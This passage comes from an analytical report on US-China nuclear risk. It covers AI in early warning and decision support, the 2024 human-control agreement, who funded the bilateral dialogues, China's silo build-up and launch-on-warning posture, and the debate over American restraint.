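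AI might also summarise the evidence for leaders and suggest responses, which could give them more time to decide. In the earlier false-alarm example, cutting the analysts' check from five minutes to one would leave the leader 14 minutes instead of ten. But commanders might use the saved minutes to plan a faster launch, and a rival who expected this would feel pressure to move faster too. Participants in the 2025 fail-safe dialogue discussed joint measures that could give leaders more time.

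The third worry matters most to China, which relies partly on missiles that trucks can move and hide. An hour after a satellite spots a launcher that can travel at 60 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. After five minutes, that area is only about 79 square kilometres. Real launchers keep mostly to roads and can hide in tunnels, so these figures only show how quickly the search area grows with time. More satellites would supply more frequent images, and AI could search them faster than any team of analysts.

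China could react without proof that the United States can use AI to find its hidden missiles. In late 2019, Chinese experts told Americans that surveillance along China's coast, where the PLA has strategic forces, could lead Beijing to adjust the size of its arsenal. AI strengthens that argument. A government that fears losing its missiles can build more or prepare to launch them before they are hit.

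### Human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, describes the agreement as non-binding. It rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, which neither government was likely to want, but does little about the three worries above. For example, a president could still order a launch because software had mistaken a rocket for an attack, and the decision would count as human control.

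Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the autonomous launch scenario, although they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. The centre is nonetheless hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly, so rules made now would not go out of date as fast as AI changes. Many AI standards and testing methods are also public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes. The argument about slow adoption is weaker for decision support, since a staff officer can use a commercial AI model long before anyone formally connects one to a nuclear system.

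The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 has no separate point on AI, though the dialogue it promised on nuclear risks could include AI. In April, before Trump's visit to Beijing, NTI gathered 25 experts and officials to hear Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese specialist in nuclear policy and new technology, discuss the obstacles to a dialogue on nuclear weapons and AI. The group wanted presidents to direct their governments to reduce these risks. The older series had lacked such direction.

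### Who paid for the AI discussions

| Dialogue or project | Main organisers | Place of AI | Funder named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1.5 series, 2004 to 2019 | Pacific Forum and others, with two Chinese institutes | Minor | US Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
| Shanghai round, March 2024 | David Santoro on the American side | One of several disputed technologies | None |
| Shanghai dialogue, July 2025 | American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a Harvard project and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences | Part of a suggestion on emerging technologies | None |
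| Fail-safe dialogue, 2025 and 2026 rounds | NTI, Grandview and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network | Possible cause of unintended use | None besides the organisers |
| Strategic security dialogue, December 2025 | Grandview and Inter Mediate | On the agenda | China-United States Exchange Foundation |
| Research project, from 2026 | Perry World House | Central | Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and unnamed others |

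The Hong Kong foundation provided money for the December 2025 dialogue, and its president, James Chau, moderated several of the panels. A month after the dialogue, Inter Mediate won $440,000 from Carnegie Corporation and Founders Pledge for work on crisis channels between nuclear rivals.

The Perry World House project deals most directly with AI. The two-year, $385,000 project will look for steps on which the United States and China could agree, according to Perry World House (2026). One of its two leaders, Fiona Cunningham, is a former Ploughshares grantee, but its funding came through a consortium of funders that chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) does not mention Ploughshares, but it credits part of the project's support to "Other Funder(s)". Ploughshares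 could therefore have contributed, though there is no evidence that it did.

Two organisers of the fail-safe dialogue have also received Ploughshares grants. Ploughshares' older list shows that NTI's grants were for staff time on a roundtable about the arms race and for a communications strategy, while the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's grant was for promoting the views of Pacific Islanders. None of these purposes involves China or AI.

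Other foundations have put much larger sums into the subject. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) announced seven grants of $300,000 to $500,000 each for research on how AI and other technologies affect nuclear risk. It is also paying for a two-year training programme because most nuclear experts outside government lack the technical knowledge to assess AI (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, 2025).

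If Ploughshares has funded any US-China discussion of AI, it most likely took place during the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's exercise. The exercise could easily have included a faulty AI warning in a nuclear crisis, but the published grant description does not include the scenario.

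## What grantees' research found about China's nuclear forces

China does not publish the size of its nuclear arsenal, so much of the public evidence comes from satellite images. In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of Middlebury used commercial images to identify 119 nearly identical construction sites near Yumen, in China's western desert. They concluded that China was digging silos, underground tubes for launching long-range missiles. A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami that would probably hold about 110 more. Ploughshares has funded both Lewis's monitoring and the federation's warhead analysis, but its grant descriptions do not mention these discoveries.

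The images show where and when China dug the silos, but not whether they hold missiles. Lewis suggested that China might be planning to move a small number of missiles among many silos. An attacker who did not know which silos were full would have to hit all of them. At two warheads per silo, destroying 25 missiles hidden among 230 silos would take 460 warheads. In its 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that more than 100 of the silos probably held missiles, but outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind that judgment.

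Warheads are harder to count than launchers, so the federation's researchers count launchers and estimate how many warheads each missile carries. A hundred missiles could carry 100 warheads or 300. The federation's total of about 620 is therefore partly a judgement, because nobody outside China has seen the missiles opened.

### The case that China is moving towards launch under attack

Silos cannot move and an enemy can locate them, so a country that relies on them has a reason to fire before an attack lands. Tong Zhao received a Ploughshares grant to study whether China might adopt such a launch posture. The most likely product is *Is China Changing Its Nuclear Launch Strategy?*, which Foreign Policy published online on August 5, 2025, and in print that October as *China May Be Changing Its Nuclear Strategy*. Its subject matches the grant, but no known acknowledgement confirms that the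 grant supported the article or Zhao's two longer studies for the Carnegie Endowment.

In the article's opening, reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/7/25* (2025), Zhao writes that China used to keep its weapons on low alert in peacetime, while the superpowers did not. China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so retaliation might have taken hours or even days. Chinese leaders accepted that delay because they cared most about control. In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019), Fiona Cunningham describes a system built for retaliation with land-based missiles, under rules that date from 1967. Cunningham found that when strict control by the top leaders conflicted with the survival of the command system, the leaders chose control. The study predates Cunningham's Ploughshares grant by about four years.

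In an abstract for a February 2026 seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Zhao wrote that China appears to be developing satellites and ground radars that could detect an incoming attack in time for its leaders to retaliate before the warheads explode. But Zhao (2015) pointed out in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* that early-warning sensors can also serve missile defence, so they are weak evidence of change on their own.

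The case is stronger when the sensors, missiles and command system are considered together. In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, Logan and Saunders (2025) concluded that China has sensors that can detect and track an attack, forces that can launch at short notice and a command structure that can process the warning and send the order. These are enough for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture, but they concluded that the Chinese military did not appear to have adopted it yet. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had paid for the older US-China dialogue, commissioned their study.

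Mount (2024) reports that the Pentagon, in its 2023 assessment, expected many of China's new silo and submarine weapons to be ready for launch on warning, even if China kept storing the warheads for its truck-mounted missiles centrally. A Chinese diplomat could then truthfully say that China stores warheads centrally, but this would apply to a shrinking share of the arsenal.

Zhao's premise is therefore correct about China's capability, but it is still a forecast about China's policy. Only Chinese orders or exercises could establish whether the leaders intend to use the option, and Beijing keeps those secret.

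### How a launch could happen by mistake

The main danger of prompt launch is the short time for decisions, which Zhao argues would raise both the chance and the consequences of technical or human error. Chinese leaders might also misread what they saw. The earlier example of a false alarm, which left about ten minutes for judgement, assumed a missile from the American interior. A submarine in the western Pacific could fire from much closer. If its missile took 15 minutes to arrive, China would not have the 20 minutes that the example allowed for checking the signal, reaching the leader and launching its missiles. It would have to skip steps or authorise officers to launch without waiting for the leader, which its system was designed to prevent.

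*Launch Under Attack*, an analysis of the American case on the website War on the Rocks, argues that the country will retaliate against a real attack whether or not it can launch early. The option to launch early therefore makes a decision to use nuclear weapons more likely only when the warning is false.

That argument is weaker for China than for the United States. American submarines at sea would survive almost any first strike, so the United States could wait and still retaliate. A Chinese leader might fear that waiting would leave too few missiles to get through American defences. If so, launching early could determine whether China could retaliate at all. Launching early would help if China's other forces are as vulnerable as its planners fear. The more mobile missiles and submarines China can count on to survive, the less it gains from accepting the risk of launching on a false alarm.

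New technology could make false alarms rarer but also weaken the checks on them. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and ground radars detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors but could not affect the radars. Under the principle American planners call dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics must each detect an attack.

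Chinese experts seem to favor a different solution. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* finds them interested in combining data from different sensors and optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. The foundation expects Beijing to prefer such technical fixes to political safeguards that would slow the response. If a satellite network and a radar network each wrongly report an attack on one day in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one program merges their data and a flaw in it can cause a false alarm by itself, the false alarm rate depends on the program alone. The foundation considers fully automated retaliation unlikely. A leader would still decide, but would see one combined assessment instead of two independent reports.

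Zhao (2025) noted on Bluesky that the article also proposes ways to reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. Several measures follow from its argument. China could require separate confirmation from satellites and radars, which would take a few more minutes. It could keep warheads off some of its silo-based missiles, which would rule out a hasty launch of those missiles but also give up the deterrent benefit. Advance notice of missile tests and space launches would remove some innocent causes of alarm. China has had such an arrangement with Russia since 2009 and could extend it to the United States without revealing how many warheads it has.

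None of these measures would help much if Chinese leaders believed an American first strike was likely, because leaders who expect an attack give more weight to ambiguous signals, however good their sensors are. The reasons for China's build-up therefore matter as much as the technology.

### Why China is building more

One explanation for China's nuclear buildup is that Chinese leaders fear their deterrent would not survive an attack. Well before the silos appeared, Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that American capabilities could put strong pressure on China either to expand its forces or to abandon its strategy of riding out an attack and then retaliating. They classed launch on warning as a first-use posture, a classification Chinese officials would dispute. China has since expanded its forces and built much of what it would need to launch on warning.

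Chinese military writings support this account. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA, found that many Chinese authors once thought a small stockpile was enough. They credited mutual vulnerability with allowing China to keep its no-first-use pledge. More recent authors worry that conventional precision weapons and missile defences could undermine a nuclear deterrent without any use of nuclear weapons. CEPA, a think tank that focuses on transatlantic security, also considers American decisions the key influence on China's posture and cites President Trump's missile shield as an example. Trump ordered the shield in January 2025, but the silos had been under construction since at least early 2021, so it can help explain why China keeps building but not why it started.

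*Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) finds fear for survival too narrow an explanation for the changes and emphasises politics. It reports that Chinese officials increasingly make clear that China and the United States must stabilise their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises a later essay by Zhao on the causes. According to that summary, Chinese leaders came to believe that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. They thought a larger arsenal would shake American confidence in its "overall dominance" and make Washington treat China with more respect.

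If Zhao is right, no particular number of warheads would be enough. A planner who wants 50 warheads to survive and reach their targets can calculate how many to build from estimates of American accuracy and defences, but a leader who wants respect can't calculate how many will earn it. Such a leader would stop building when American behaviour changed or the cost became too high. This would also explain China's habit of suspending nuclear talks over Taiwan. American arms controllers see Taiwan as an unrelated dispute, but a leader who sees the arsenal as political leverage would connect the two.

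The most alarming explanation is that the arsenal would give China cover for a conventional war. If each side feared nuclear retaliation, both might hold back their nuclear weapons while they fought over Taiwan, and some Chinese delegates in Shanghai were certain that China would win such a war. Lower-yield weapons would add to this cover by letting China answer a limited American nuclear strike without attacking American cities. Mount reports that the Pentagon thinks China probably seeks such weapons to give it "proportional response options". In *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States*, Lee and Lee (2025) expect China to become the United States' nuclear peer in numbers and quality by the early to mid-2030s, with smaller weapons that it could use in a conflict.

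CEPA finds no substantial evidence that Beijing will turn to nuclear weapons as its main source of pressure in a conventional war, as Russia has. Cunningham's book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* gives a reason to doubt that it will, arguing that China sought leverage from cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons and conventional missiles because these let it pressure an opponent without threatening nuclear use. But an arsenal can still provide cover for an invasion of Taiwan by discouraging American nuclear threats, even if China never makes a nuclear threat of its own. CEPA's evidence therefore counts more against Chinese nuclear coercion than against the cover explanation as a whole.

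The silos fit all three explanations, so satellite images have not settled the argument. Lower-yield warheads would be better evidence for the third, since they add little to a force meant only to survive and retaliate against cities. If the build-up levelled off once China was confident it could retaliate, that would favour the first explanation, while continued growth would favour the second or third. On present evidence, China's wish for a larger force is best explained by fear that its existing one would not survive an attack. Zhao's political account best explains why China's leaders have been so unwilling to say how large a force they want.

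Cunningham's Ploughshares project was meant to address this question directly, but it is not clear whether the planned article has appeared. She discussed her book, including how to do research with published Chinese military documents, in ChinaTalk's interview *Under the Nuclear Shadow*. The book covers a much wider subject, and nothing in the interview links it to the grant. Ploughshares describes the Defense Priorities paper as being about China's nuclear expansion but does not indicate which explanation the paper favours.

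### The limits of texts and interviews

*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), published by CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that official Chinese documents, which show what Beijing is willing to promise in public, still consistently describe a minimum, defensive deterrent and no first use. It also reports growing Chinese interest in early-warning counterstrike and tactical weapons. Jiang (2026), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, presents the no-first-use pledge as evidence of self-restraint by a country that had faced US nuclear coercion in the 1950s and a Soviet nuclear threat in the 1960s. That history helps explain why Chinese experts take the pledge seriously, but it doesn't show how a leader would act with ten minutes to decide.

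The official texts also contain little detail. Zhao told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo that China has never explained its nuclear doctrine beyond a few principles (Kuo, 2025, *Carnegie's Tong Zhao on the Expansion of China's Nuclear Arsenal*). Military textbooks and journals go into more detail, but an officer who writes about tactical weapons may be describing a plan, arguing for one or following a foreign debate. A change of view by many writers at about the same time is better evidence of a shift than any single passage.

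Interviews can show how Chinese experts interpret American actions, and can correct a mistranslation or a misunderstanding about a term. They are less useful for learning why China's leaders chose to build up its nuclear forces. According to Semafor, Zhao has written that many senior Chinese officials and experts are uninformed about the government's nuclear strategy. Interviewees may therefore sincerely offer guesses, and several may offer the same guess because they have read the same official line. The same problem affects Zhao's political explanation, which concerns the beliefs of a few leaders whom no outside researcher can question. It also limits what unofficial dialogue can achieve, because Chinese delegates can't disclose decisions they haven't been told about.

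### Whether restraint would slow the build-up

American officials often treat the build-up as part of a wider challenge. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes Air Force general Andrew Gebara, who called it part of "a broader project to reshape the Indo-Pacific". Secretary of State Marco Rubio has warned that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers. Trump told American commanders in September 2025 that China would be equal to the United States in five years. To match the present American stockpile by then, China would have to add more than 700 warheads a year. It has added roughly 50 a year since 2019.

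Forecasts that China will become a nuclear peer of the United States look more plausible if they refer to deployed weapons. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) uses a projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035. That is about 40 per cent of the total American stockpile, but close to the 1,550 long-range warheads New START allowed the United States to deploy. The remaining American warheads include a large reserve, which would matter much more in a long arms race than in the first hour of a war.

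Critics of restraint have a good historical argument, since the United States has cut its stockpile by more than a quarter from the 5,113 warheads it had in 2009, while China has expanded its own. If China wants usable weapons for a war over Taiwan, as Lee and Lee's account implies, further American restraint would only make that war less risky for Beijing, and dialogue would give China time to continue its expansion.

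Cutting old US warheads was not enough to prevent China's nuclear expansion. But those cuts were a poor test of the restraint Chinese experts had asked for, because the United States kept improving its missile defences and conventional weapons, which Chinese participants in the older dialogue had said might force China to expand. A fairer test would be for Washington to limit something that threatens Chinese missiles and see whether construction slowed. No administration has tried this, and none is likely to soon with Golden Dome under way.

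Some proposals for restraint would require smaller concessions. Adam Mount's study recommends that American leaders adopt an internal policy of relying less on nuclear first use, even if they never announce it. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network also published the study, though the network's Ploughshares grant was for unrelated work. Mount (2024) does not expect talks on no first use to change the American position, but thinks they could help each side understand the other's doctrine. In response to the objection that acknowledging mutual vulnerability would reward China's expansion, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* argues that the real beneficiaries would be the billions of people at less risk of nuclear war. This answers the moral part of the objection, but China might not build any less in return, and Japan or South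 Korea might start to doubt American protection.

Zhao's most recent study, *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), takes a position between these camps. It examines why each government sees the other's strategy as aggressive and its own as a response. Chinese analysts judge a nuclear strategy by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They think the American strategy is the dangerous one on both counts, because Washington keeps the option of first use and plans to limit damage to itself by destroying enemy weapons. American strategists see damage limitation as common sense for a country with the means to do it. They expect China to behave like any other nuclear power and threaten escalation if it is losing a conventional war.

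The paper covers six areas of dispute, including missile defence, outer space and the credibility of no first use. Zhao analyses each and makes recommendations on matters such as transparency, signalling and restraint, but he sees "little foreseeable prospect" of immediate arms control agreements. Matthew Kroenig, who has long argued for American nuclear superiority, is more ambitious about arms control. He and Alyxandra Marine want Washington to pursue a three-way agreement because they consider bilateral ones inadequate. In *Trilateral "Denuclearization"*, Williams (2026) similarly urges the United States to use a leaders' meeting to prepare for three-way arms control, and to outcompete Beijing and Moscow in nuclear diplomacy.

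Zhao replies to the critics that both governments should examine the drawbacks of their own policies before assuming the worst about the other's. This is sensible advice if each side is mostly reacting to the other, but risky for Washington if Chinese leaders have already decided to use the arsenal as cover for a war. Zhao asks for restraint from China as well as the United States. In September 2025, after China paraded its new nuclear missiles through Beijing, he argued in the *Economist* that the build-up was against China's interests and that Beijing would gain more by taking the lead on nuclear rules.
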